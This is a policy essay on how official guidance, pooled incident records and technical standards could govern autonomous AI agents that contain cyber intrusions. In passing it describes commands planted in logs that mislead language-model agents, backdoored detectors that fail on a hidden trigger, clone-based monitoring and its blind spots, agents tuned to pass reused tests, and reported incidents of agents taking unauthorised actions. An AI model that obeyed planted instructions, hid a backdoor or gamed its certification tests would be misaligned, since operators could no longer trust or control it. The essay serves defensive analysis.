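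Shajari tested the idea on a simulated trading system, so there is no evidence yet from security. The idea also depends on somebody recording that the server's role matters and on the software detecting the change. A hospital that forgets to update its list of machines may forget to update those records too.

### Attackers who stay outside the envelope

The company in *SecODD*'s example restricts its agent during maintenance, so an intruder could wait for the Sunday maintenance window. An intruder who could forge a maintenance notice would not have to wait. Keeping the envelope secret is only a partial defence, because an attacker can buy the product and many customers will probably keep its default settings.

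Kang, Yun and Choi recognise that attackers will target the agent's guardrails and logs, which is one reason they want evidence kept beyond the agent's reach. Protected logs would help reconstruct the Sunday intrusion afterwards but would not stop it. The milder measures in the lockout scenario would be more useful, because the agent could still slow an intruder's login attempts during maintenance. For anything stronger, the company needs an analyst on duty whenever the agent cannot act, so an envelope that removes the agent's powers on Sunday nights should come with a plan for staffing those hours.

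### Emergencies and exceptions

Both schemes allow exceptions. Yazdinejad and colleagues would let an agent alter safety-critical controls under "emergency authority". *SecODD* lets observed conditions extend the envelope temporarily. For example, a strong sign of ransomware and a recent attestation (a check that a system is in a trusted state) could together allow the agent to isolate a live server that is normally off limits.

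That exception could permit the mistake in *SecODD*'s first scenario. Mass file-renaming is a strong sign of ransomware, and a server might well pass the attestation during an approved migration. An attacker could also imitate that sign to get the server shut down. *SecODD* recommends requiring two independent indicators after the incident, but it would make more sense to make this a condition of the exception from the start.

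Experience in hospitals suggests that people also use exceptions too freely. Many hospitals let staff open a patient's record in an emergency without the usual permission, and rely on later audits to catch abuse. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) found from the logs of one hospital system that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way.

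Those staff were probably trying to care for patients under rules that didn't fit their work, and a SOC manager will be under similar pressure during an attack. Each exception should expire automatically and name the person who granted it. If managers grant the same exception every week, they should either add it to the envelope, with the required tests, or stop granting it.

### The limits of the comparison with cars

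*SecODD* lists three differences between cars and cyber defence. A car crash happens in one place, while a wrong action on a shared login service can affect many organisations at once. A defensive agent depends on a long chain of models, software and services from different suppliers. Unlike a car, it also has opponents who adapt to it. In response, *SecODD* proposes recording which version of every component influenced an action, and protecting the logs and controls from attack. These measures are more useful for investigating failures than for predicting them.

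Self-driving cars also produce far more evidence about ordinary safety than security agents do. Waymo reported more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving by December 2025. A SOC that receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which one in 10,000 is real, sees about 36 real attacks a year. The SOC would need a very long time to learn from so few attacks how its agent behaves at the edges of the envelope, and both the agent and the attackers would change in the meantime.

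## Official guidance and the analysis of best practice

On the figures above, one SOC sees about 36 real attacks a year, and a hundred SOCs of the same size would see about 3,600. By pooling their records, they could learn in a year what would take one of them a century. Best-practice analysis is a policy instrument based on this kind of pooling. A government agency, trade body or research institute collects records of how organisations use a tool, compares the results and publishes what works. The findings are not binding, and the work can start before anyone knows enough to write a standard.

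Government agencies have issued advice on defensive agents ahead of the analysis of best practice. Between December 2025 and August 2026, they published three sets of advice that deal with when a person must be involved in an AI system's actions. These rest mostly on lists of risks, hypothetical scenarios and a few incidents.

### What organisations would have to record

A useful comparison needs four kinds of record:

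- deployments: what each agent may do, on which systems, and how many actions it took
- false containments, with their causes and costs
- near misses: mistaken actions that a person or a fixed rule stopped in time
- overrides: who stepped in, how long they took and what they knew

The number of actions matters as much as the number of mistakes. Suppose one company's agent made 12 false containments out of 6,000 in a year, and another's made three out of 100. Their error rates are 0.2% and 3%, so the first agent is better even though it made more mistakes.

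Override records are harder to interpret. If nobody overrode an agent all month, it may have made no mistakes, or the analysts may have missed the ones it made. Somebody has to investigate a sample of the unchallenged actions to find out.

Organisations also use their agents on different systems, which can reverse the result of a simple comparison. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 containments from companies that require approval and 1,000 from companies that let the agent act alone:

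| | Approval required | Agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops: false containments | 2 of 200 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Servers: false containments | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All machines | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |

Requiring approval halves the error rate on both kinds of machine, but the overall error rate is more than twice as high with approval because the companies that require it mostly use their agents on servers, where errors are more common. A published average would therefore mislead companies about which practice is better. The researchers would also need to know how far real attacks spread while agents wait for approval, since fewer false containments may not be worth the extra damage.

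No company could do this alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%, researchers need about 2,300 containments under each arrangement. A company that contains one machine a day would take more than 12 years to reach that number for both arrangements, but 20 such companies together could do it in about eight months.

Even a full record may leave the cause of a failure in dispute. *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, recounts a newspaper's claim that an AI agent disrupted one of Amazon's cloud systems for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Both accounts could be true, because a badly set permission may have allowed the agent to do the damage. A shared database should therefore record permissions and agents' actions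 separately, so that companies do not have to choose one cause.

### Why companies withhold the records

According to *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a joint report from CSET and the Alan Turing Institute by Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), companies treat data about their networks and attacks on them as proprietary, and must also protect their clients' privacy and commercial confidences. Governments restrict data on threats and weaknesses for national security reasons, and data protection rules can delay the sharing of the rest.

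Reports of false containments are probably even harder for companies to share than reports of attacks. A company that is attacked is a victim, but one whose agent shut down a customer's server may have caused the harm itself, and its report could become evidence in a lawsuit. Sharing override records would also show attackers how long the night shift takes to respond.

Some failures are too public to hide, such as CrowdStrike's 2024 outage, of which the company published a detailed analysis. Google, however, has not said what prompted the Railway suspension. The public record therefore contains a few highly visible failures and very few near misses, which are the least harmful mistakes to learn from.

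Lohn and colleagues suggest that governments change the incentives by adjusting liability, privacy or antitrust rules. They also propose a controlled facility where developers could test agents on realistic networks without seeing their details. Tests there could show how different agents perform under the same conditions, though an agent might extract some of the networks' details. The tests would not show how often tired analysts at real companies approve mistakes, so governments would still need the companies' own records.

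### Expert agreement and practice shown to work

Publications on best practice often mix two kinds of claim: that experts in the field think a practice is sensible, and that comparing results with and without the practice has shown that it works.

Experiments have found that people rely less on a machine's wrong recommendations if they make their own decision first. The advice to start an agent on low-risk tasks, however, rests on expert judgement. The advice is sensible, because a company that follows it unnecessarily loses only some time, and agencies can't wait for trials before issuing guidance. But experts' intuitions can be wrong. The meta-analyses found that combinations of people and AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone, although most people would expect a human check to improve an accurate machine's decisions.

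A publisher should therefore say which kind of claim it is making. A SOC with a small budget could then start with the practices that have measured effects and know which of the others to drop first if they proved expensive.

### The policy agenda of 2023

The report by Lohn and colleagues was closer to expert consensus. They reviewed the research, ran some small computing experiments and interviewed 23 specialists from government, industry, universities and defence research over the winter of 2022–23. They found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use and expected the technology to take years. Most of their nine recommendations were about helping a young field grow, and the rest were about steering it.

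On human-machine teaming, they agreed that the need for speed means an agent must have some authority to act without approval. But they pointed out that even human defenders rarely have full freedom to take risky steps such as wiping someone's computer. They proposed a scale of autonomy like the one for self-driving cars, with the level depending on how complex an action is and how much harm an error would do. Policymakers could then set testing requirements for each level, adjust the levels to the threat, and decide whether some actions should always need a person.

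They also gave two reasons not to assume that people are too slow. Large files take time to copy, and automated attackers may move slowly to avoid detection. A defender could also slow the network down or switch to manual operation during an attack. That would work for a university's file server, but much less well for a payments system.

Several of the recommendations have since been followed at least in part, although the report may not have been the reason.

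| Recommendation in 2023 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Build larger, more realistic simulators | Partly done: researchers have tested agents on networks with real software and simulated users |
| Hold competitions with prizes | Done for one task: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge covered finding and repairing flaws, but not containing intruders |
| Assure funding for at least five to ten years | Uncertain: funding for Britain's ARCD programme ended in March 2025, and Cyber Shield is still a plan |
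| Find out whether building defensive agents requires attacking ones | Still open: Cyber Shield is due to include both |
| Set thresholds for authorising agents | Partly done: official advice sorts actions by risk |
| Share data on networks and attacks | Little visible progress: agencies were still asking for more sharing in May 2026 |

The most important unfinished work is setting the thresholds. Lohn and colleagues wanted targets for capability and trustworthiness, matched to the risk of each decision. For example, a target might let an agent isolate laptops without human approval once fewer than 5% of its isolations in testing were mistaken and staff could reverse each one within ten minutes. Official advice since then has been to assess the risk of each action, but organisations still have to choose the thresholds themselves.

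The agenda is also dated because it focused on agents trained by reinforcement learning. SOCs now more widely use agents that run on language models, which a sentence in a log file can mislead. Better reinforcement learning simulators do little to address that weakness.

### When a person must approve

The three recent sets of advice give different answers to the question of when a person must approve an agent's action.

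CISA published the earliest of these documents, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. It is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The principles cover machine learning, language models and agents, whether or not the AI is used for security.

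The principles tell operators to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", citing safety and latency, the delay before a system responds. Safety is a good reason to require human approval, but latency is a strange one, because an AI system that is too slow for a control process will be even slower if it has to wait for a person. It makes more sense to leave fast control to conventional automation, and the principles also tell operators to ensure that AI-enabled processes can fall back to conventional automation or manual control.

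The word "limit" leaves room for exceptions. The principles are firmer about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments because they can produce plausible but false information. Neither rule clearly settles whether the substation agent may reroute control traffic in milliseconds. CISA also encourages operators to push data out of the OT network to the AI, so that the AI has no lasting access into that network. This might restrict the agent more in practice, because from outside it could detect an attack on a relay but would have no standing connection through which to respond.

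The evidence is mainly a table of risks and their possible effects. In a worked example, a fictional operator assesses AI that predicts generator failures, but its targets, such as 25% less downtime, are also fictional.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026, covers agents built on language models in government, critical infrastructure and industry. Most playbooks and agents trained only by reinforcement learning therefore fall outside its main scope. Its general rule is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

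The detailed recommendations allow more than that rule does. Under them, organisations should prevent agents from carrying out high-impact actions without prior human approval, and put checkpoints before actions where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. An agent confined to low-risk tasks would never reach those checkpoints. ASD's ACSC also recommends requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person's approval when the stakes are high. The recommendations are most naturally read as letting an agent prepare a high-impact action, but not take it without human approval.

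This is the clearest demand for approval in the three documents, but the organisation still has to decide what counts as high-impact. It is supposed to classify each action by likely impact, likelihood and reversibility. A company that wants more automation could rate suspending an administrator's account as low-risk because the suspension can be reversed.

The guidance illustrates the risks with five hypothetical scenarios, including one in which a patching agent deletes firewall logs. ASD's ACSC describes the relevant standards as immature and says that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security. It asks researchers to build better tests and share the results.

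Britain's NCSC, one of those six agencies, published interim guidance on 20 August 2026. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that it is mainly for organisations building environments where agents will have significant autonomy. The guidance distinguishes people in, on and out of the loop, and recommends human oversight for higher-risk uses, alongside limits enforced by technical controls. It also recommends that named people be responsible for what the agent does and that somebody monitor it in real time.

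An analyst who watches the agent and can stop it would seem to satisfy the August advice on oversight, even without approving its actions in advance. The May guidance, however, would require her to approve a high-impact action first. The NCSC may have meant the two to be read together. It plans to replace the interim advice with formal guidance.

| Action by an agent built on a language model | December 2025 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
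|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop | Outside the scope | May act alone if the organisation rates the task low-risk | Depends on the organisation's tolerance for risk |
| Shut down a payments server | Outside the scope | A person approves first | A person oversees, and can halt the agent |
| Open a circuit breaker on the grid | Limit this without a human in the loop | A person approves first | A person oversees, and can halt the agent |

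The August advice seems the best supported by evidence. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the advice followed several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* adds that it came after an incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute, which identified human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage in a test case. One case shows that human review can help, but not how often it would or whether approval works better than monitoring.

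Advice for agents in general can also be hard to apply to defensive ones. The NCSC recommends running agents in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, with no network access by default. A defensive agent has to reach the machines it protects, so its sandbox may need to include thousands of laptops. The advice to "pull the plug" after an incident doesn't cover what should happen to machines the agent has already isolated.

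### How well the advice fits the evidence

Turner quotes the NCSC's warning not to rely on prompting alone, and Shah's tests with commands planted in logs support it. An instruction such as "never isolate the records server" could also be lost during a long task, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once and its software may compress earlier parts of the conversation. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions, but a separate program that blocks the action would be safer.

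The log filter described earlier also gives some support to the May guidance's recommendation to filter inputs for hidden instructions. The recommendation to have agents check one another is weaker, because the same attack often works on different models.

CISA advises operators to ask for AI outputs that document how the system reached its decision, so that people can understand and check them. Research on automation bias suggests that such explanations can make people trust a machine too much. A better suggestion from CISA is to train staff to check AI output against independent sources, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

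The NCSC also suggests running agents during office hours at first, and adding nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This limits early risk, but organisations should run override drills at night before they extend the hours.

### Whether caution and rapid adoption are compatible

On 6 March 2026, eight weeks before the May guidance, the White House published President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) describes six pillars, each mirroring earlier government policy. Cyber Daily quotes the strategy's promise to introduce AI tools swiftly to detect, divert and deceive attackers. The strategy also promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption. Two US agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, then helped to write the May guidance, which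 confines agentic AI to low-risk tasks.

The two positions are compatible for much of ordinary defence. The strategy says that AI should expand defence "securely", which allows limits, and the guidance restricts what an agent may do but not how many organisations may use one. If 10,000 companies let agents sort alerts and isolate laptops this year, adoption would be rapid and most of the tasks would still be low-risk. The agencies do not seem to have meant to exclude security work, since an NCSC article on the guidance, reprinted by New Business, names cyber defence as an area where agents can help.

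The word "non-sensitive" is more of an obstacle. A defensive agent often has to read emails, login records and suspicious files, and in a hospital some of those files will be about patients. Read strictly, the guidance would keep agents away from much of this material even with read-only access. The agencies could fix this by treating permission to read separately from permission to act.

The guidance conflicts with machine-speed defence for systems such as backups and login servers, where it requires a person's approval and where either a delay or a mistaken action can do serious harm. A government that wanted agents to protect these systems at machine speed would have to depart from the guidance or wait for better evidence. "Disruption" is even harder to reconcile with the guidance, because interfering with an attacker's systems cannot sensibly be called low-risk.

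In Britain, the same tension exists within one agency, the NCSC, which is advising caution now while it plans research that might justify more autonomy later. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a system that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC envisages agents that defend against threats without necessarily needing human intervention. But Cyber Shield will also require reliable and explainable AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and individual organisations would keep control of their own agents.

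The May guidance allows the same sequence, since it asks for caution until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. In the United States, it is unclear who will do that work in the meantime. Fattahi (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, points out that the strategy arrived amid deep cuts to CISA, one of the agencies best placed to collect evidence from companies. If adoption speeds up while that capacity shrinks, more companies will have to discover the same mistakes on their own.

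### What voluntary advice can achieve

Agencies can issue guidance quickly. The NCSC published interim advice while still working on the formal version, which would be hard to do with a law. Guidance also gives a security manager something to show a board that wants to buy an agent and enable all its features. It is free, which matters to a small hospital that cannot pay a consultant to design an approval process.

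Official guidance cannot make a careless company take security seriously, and the organisations most likely to read a long document on agents are probably those that already do. EDUCAUSE, a US association for technology in higher education, found no new regulatory obligations for its member universities and colleges in the March strategy or the accompanying executive order.

There appears to be no published count of organisations that follow any of the three sets of advice. Most respondents to Darktrace's survey let AI act only with human approval, which resembles what the agencies recommend. But they may do so because they distrust the tools, or because vendors shipped the tools with approval switched on. Most SOCs in the SANS survey had not made AI part of a defined workflow, so many probably lack the written limits that the advice starts from.

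The record of older security advice is discouraging. The NCSC says that standard good practice would stop nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen, which implies that many victims were not following advice that had been available for years. In its November 2026 news release *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. A comment in RUSI's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall* (2025) described an agency that seemed frustrated with companies that could make more secure technology but didn't. The advice may still have had some effect, because nobody knows how many more attacks would have succeeded without it.

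An agency could directly measure the effect of requiring a named owner to approve any action on a critical server. If 40 organisations volunteered to adopt this rule, the agency could pick 20 at random to start now and let the others start in six months. It would learn more by comparing false containments, override times and losses from real attacks in the two groups than by conducting another round of expert interviews. Shutdowns of critical servers are rare, so the trial would need planted mistakes or simulated attacks to produce enough cases. RUSI, a British security think tank, notes that the NCSC already invests in research on which interventions work.

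Advice can also become binding when someone with bargaining power requires others to follow it. Microsoft, for example, requires gradual updates from members of its antivirus partner programme. CISA encourages infrastructure operators to require vendors by contract to explain their AI features and let customers turn them off. It also says that vendors should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. If large customers insisted on such disclosure, they would obtain some of the near-miss records that companies now keep private.

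A contract needs terms that both sides can check. "A person must approve high-impact actions" is reasonable advice, but a vendor and a hospital could sign a contract with that term and still disagree about whether suspending a doctor's account at three in the morning is high-impact.

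## Technical standards, testing and certification for defensive AI

A technical standard could settle that disagreement before anyone signs the contract. It might define a high-impact action as any that takes a clinical system or a clinician's account offline, and describe a pass-or-fail test for agents. The hospital could then cite the standard in one line of its contract.

Standards bodies use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. "Operators should involve people in serious actions" is advice, whereas "The agent shall not suspend a clinician's account without a recorded approval from a named person" is a requirement, because a tester can try to make the agent suspend an account and then look for the approval record.

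### How standards are made and gain force

Committees of experts from companies, governments and universities write most technical standards. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national standards bodies propose a topic, comment on successive drafts and vote on the result. The process usually takes about three years. Many of the experts work for vendors. They know the technology best, but they have an interest in requirements that their products already meet.

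A standard binds a company only when someone with power over that company requires it, as large buyers can through procurement. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* notes that the Pentagon has often required suppliers to comply with cybersecurity standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The law firm expects the Pentagon to consider NIST's AI guidance too, because the 2026 defence act requires it to create a security assessment framework for the AI it buys.

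Certification adds a check by an independent body, which tests a product or audits a company and issues a certificate. An insurer could charge more to cover an uncertified agent. Legislators can also give standards legal weight. Under the EU AI Act, for example, high-risk systems that meet officially recognised standards are presumed to satisfy the legal requirements those standards cover.

### Securing AI and using AI for security

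Most existing texts cover how to protect AI systems from attackers. A standard for defensive agents would also have to cover what the agent does to the network it protects. A hospital's agent could meet a standard for protecting AI systems, with carefully vetted training data and strict login rules, and still isolate the records server every Sunday because it mistakes the backup for data theft.

The official text that goes furthest towards covering both is a preliminary draft that NIST published in December 2025, written by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of 106 outcomes such as "incidents are contained", to three focus areas:

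- Secure: protecting the organisation's own AI systems
- Defend: using AI for cyber defence
- Thwart: resisting attackers who use AI

The draft proposes a priority for each outcome in each area, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational), and usually adds some advice. Under Defend, AI mostly helps people by sorting alerts and recommending containment steps, though the draft also lists automated lockdown as an opportunity. Several entries deal with human review and automated response, but each omits something a tester would need to know.

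| Outcome | Advice for defensive AI | What a tester would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the services the organisation depends on | Use human checks and confidence thresholds before acting on AI output | How high the threshold is |
| Protect networks from unauthorised access | Require human approval or policy-based checks before AI changes the network | Which changes need a person |
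| Develop software securely | Run adversarial tests, and block deployment if safety or quality drops | How large a drop |
| Triage incident reports | Include human review and validation | Whether the review comes before the action |
| Contain incidents | Be able to disable a compromised agent's autonomy or privileges rapidly | How rapidly |
| Confirm that restored systems work | Check the defensive AI's false-positive rate | What rate is acceptable |

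The word "or" in the second row matters most because it means a hospital could follow the advice by letting its agent isolate laptops under a fixed rule, with nobody approving each isolation. The draft is therefore as compatible with an operating envelope as with a human in the loop.

Megas and colleagues describe setting the priorities as a subjective exercise, based on field observations and subject expertise. Under Defend, triage gets a 1 and containment a 3. A 3 seems low for containment, the step where a mistake does the most immediate damage, although they add that "foundational" does not mean low priority.

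The Profile sets no testable requirement for autonomous containment, and as voluntary guidance it was not meant to. It is also unfinished. NIST said that more than 6,500 people had joined the group advising on it by the time the draft appeared, and planned a fuller draft for 2026. Comments closed on 30 January. At a workshop that month, participants raised the Profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). NIST held three more working sessions in April and May, but its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

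### Why US agencies now write "SI"

The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US executive departments and agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST has not altered the documents it has already issued.

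The new name does not indicate how capable the software is. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. The renamed Profile, however, covers the same alert-sorting tools as before, and some agencies still write "AI".

The initials SI were also already in use in NIST's catalogue of security controls, where they stand for "system and information integrity" and SI-4 is the control on system monitoring. Anyone who cites these documents in a contract should refer to them by number and define the term.

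### NIST's control overlays

NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue lists safeguards such as giving each user only the access they need. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls, adjusting their wording and recommending values for blanks that each organisation would otherwise fill in. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* proposes overlays for five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development.

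Developers of defensive agents will have to wait for NIST's guidance. In an outline published in January, NIST (2026) put the volume on agents last and planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The schedule has already slipped. NIST first aimed to release a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, then moved the target to the quarter ending in June 2026. In October 2026 the project page still offered only the January outline.

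The outline's two worked examples are AI that predicts equipment failures and AI that screens job applicants. It also assumes systems of "moderate" impact, which NIST defines as those whose failure would do serious but not severe or catastrophic harm. That assumption would be wrong for an agent that can cut a hospital off from its records, and NIST says it will revisit the assumption.

Of the candidate controls listed in the outline, SI-7(5) comes close to autonomous containment. It calls for an automatic response, such as shutting a system down, when tampering with software or data is detected. A tester could check that the shutdown happens, but the control doesn't limit how often a healthy system may be shut down by mistake. The overlay on agents could add such a limit by putting a number in one of the control's blanks. Even then, organisations could adopt "as many – or as few" of the suggestions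 as they liked, unless a buyer or regulator required more.

### ETSI and ISO/IEC

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, published EN 304 223 over the winter of 2025–26. Unlike the NIST texts, it is a formal standard with "shall" requirements. It grew out of a British government code of practice and sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems, from design to disposal. One principle, on human responsibility, calls for systems that people can oversee. An auditor could check whether a vendor had built in a means of oversight, but the standard doesn't specify how quickly anyone must be able to use it or how many healthy machines an agent may isolate.

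ISO publishes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Three of their documents are relevant, but none sets a testable requirement for autonomous containment.

| Document | Subject | Use for a defensive agent |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages AI | A certificate shows that the vendor has a process for managing risk, but not that its agent makes few mistakes |
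| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) | Ways to assess whether neural networks cope with disturbed inputs | Helps a laboratory choose methods, but contains no pass mark |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) | Controllability of automated AI, including handing control to a person | Could support a test of override latency, but sets no time limit for a SOC |

A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may advertise its agent as coming from a certified company, and a hospital buying the agent could easily misread this to mean that somebody has tested it.

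### Control instead of trust

The best-known argument about what such standards should aim for comes from Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi. In *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (2019), they objected that governments and standards bodies were trying to make people trust AI. They distinguished trusting a system, which means handing it a task with little or no control over how it does the task, from relying on it, which means keeping some control, including the ability to stop it.

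Some researchers argue that trust makes sense only if you can judge how likely a system is to behave as expected, and that you can't do this with AI in cybersecurity. An attacker may have planted a backdoor, a hidden association that makes the model misbehave when it encounters a trigger. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to read any stop sign with a special sticker as a speed limit sign. A detector with a backdoor could perform perfectly for years and then miss one particular attack. Its record wouldn't reveal the backdoor, and testers can't try every possible input. Standards should therefore ensure control over the system while it runs.

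The dispute over "trustworthy AI" is partly about words. People often trust a colleague and still check her work, and an official who uses the term may well want monitoring too. Testing can put an upper limit on how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes, so the claim that nobody can assess its behaviour goes too far. But that limit doesn't hold when an attacker chooses the cases, so an agent certified before deployment still needs monitoring afterwards.

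Taddeo and colleagues propose three measures, which they consider essential for critical infrastructure.

Suppliers should design and train their models in-house, and collect, check and store the training data themselves, because attackers often get in through outside services. However, many defensive agents now run on general-purpose language models from a few large companies, and few security vendors could afford to train an equivalent. A vendor could at least run a fixed copy of another company's model on its own servers, which would prevent unannounced changes but would not remove flaws from the original training.

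**Adversarial training.** While building a defensive system, developers should attack it with another AI and use the results to strengthen it. Standards should also set a minimum sophistication for the attacking AI, because withstanding a weak attacker is little evidence that the system is secure. NIST's draft Profile recommends adversarial training and testing but doesn't set this minimum.

**Parallel monitoring.** The supplier should keep a clone of the deployed system in controlled conditions and regularly attack it to learn how a healthy copy behaves. If the deployed system's behaviour departs from the clone's by more than a set threshold, an alarm sounds. Taddeo and colleagues thought even a threshold of zero might work for systems that met the first two conditions.

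Comparing an agent with a clone would not work well if the agent is built on a language model, which can answer the same question differently on two occasions. If the two copies disagreed by chance on 1% of 1,000 daily alerts, they would set off ten false alarms a day. A clone is good at revealing tampering with the deployed copy, but much worse at revealing a backdoor that both copies contain or a hidden instruction in a log that would mislead them both. The NIST draft calls for organisations to monitor agents for continued effectiveness, but neither it nor the ETSI and ISO/IEC texts require a clone.

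Taddeo and colleagues accept that all this may cost too much for ordinary commercial products, and that small and medium-sized companies may adopt only some of it.

### A clause that a laboratory could test

None of these documents limits how often an agent may contain the wrong thing. A clause that did so for laptops might read:

> Within its declared operating envelope, the agent shall isolate a laptop in response to no more than 0.1% of alerts caused by legitimate activity. An independent laboratory shall demonstrate this at 95% confidence on the version and settings offered for sale.

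The percentage limit means little unless it is defined as a share of alerts. A SOC with 1,000 alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless, could then wrongly isolate up to one laptop a day, which would cost about $73,000 a year at $200 per mistake. If the limit applied to all network events instead, a company with a million events a day could wrongly isolate 1,000 laptops daily and still comply.

To prove compliance, the laboratory runs the agent on n independent cases of legitimate activity. If the true rate of false containment is q, the chance of seeing no failures at all is

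(1 − q)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the agent's failure rate is about 0.1%. An agent with a higher true failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all the trials without a failure.

The test is hard for even good agents to pass, because a single failure disqualifies them. A laboratory could instead support the same bound by running about 6,300 trials and allowing up to two failures.

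| Agent's true rate of false containment | Chance of passing: 3,000 trials, no failures | Chance of passing: 6,300 trials, up to two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (at the limit) | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 74% | 97% |

An agent twice as good as the clause requires would still fail either test more than half the time, so vendors would have to aim well below the limit. The laboratory must choose the test before it sees any results.

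The trials also have to be independent. If the laboratory writes 30 scenarios and makes 100 slightly different copies of each, the agent may treat all the copies of a scenario alike. In the worst case, the test has only 30 independent trials, and a perfect score supports an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate.

An agent that never isolates anything would pass with a perfect score, so the clause needs a second requirement alongside it, such as isolating at least 90% of infected laptops within five minutes. Twenty-nine successes in a row would show at 95% confidence that an agent meets this requirement. Testing with real attacks takes far fewer trials than testing with legitimate activity because the required rate is less extreme.

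### From the test network to a real one

The upper bound applies only to the kinds of activity that the laboratory tested. Suppose that 1% of a hospital's legitimate alerts come from something missing from the test network, such as an old scanner that sends its images in an odd format, and that the agent wrongly isolates a laptop in half of those cases. If it just meets the limit on everything else, its overall rate is

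0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.6%

That is six times the limit, and more trials on the same test network would not have revealed it.

A trial on the hospital's real network in shadow mode, with the agent's actions switched off, would probably reveal it. The hospital would have 3,000 alerts in three days, and analysts would need to check only the isolations the agent proposed. But three days would miss the monthly payroll run and most maintenance, and alerts from the same day often share a cause, so the trial should last at least a month.

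Shadow mode can't replace laboratory testing. If one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, a month with 30,000 alerts will include about three, too few to show whether the agent catches 90% of attacks. Because the agent doesn't isolate any laptops in shadow mode, the trial also doesn't show what else breaks when one goes offline.

Neither kind of test covers an attacker who tricks the agent into isolating a healthy machine. A standard would need a separate test that gives a skilled team a fixed amount of time to attempt this.

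### Testing again after an update

Passing the test is evidence only about the version of the agent that was tested. A new language model, changed instructions or an extra tool could each alter the agent's behaviour, and the earlier results don't show by how much. If another company hosts the model, that company may change it without the vendor's knowledge.

Repeating the test needn't take long. If each trial takes ten minutes and the laboratory runs 20 copies of the test network, 3,000 trials take 25 hours. Writing new cases is harder. If the laboratory reuses the old ones, the vendor can adjust the agent until it passes them, and the score will no longer be much of a guide to how the agent performs on others.

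Even 25 hours is too long for some updates. Before its 2024 outage, CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 sets of detection patterns a day, and waiting for laboratory tests would leave customers exposed to new attacks. A standard could let new patterns raise alerts at once, but prevent the agent from isolating anything based on a new pattern until it had passed a short test and a staged release.

The certificate should also list the changes that cancel it. A new model would require the full test. For a smaller change, the laboratory might run 300 new cases and rely on the vendor to keep counting false containments in service, since 300 cases can show only that the false containment rate is below about 1%.

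### Ageing rules, gamed tests and who pays

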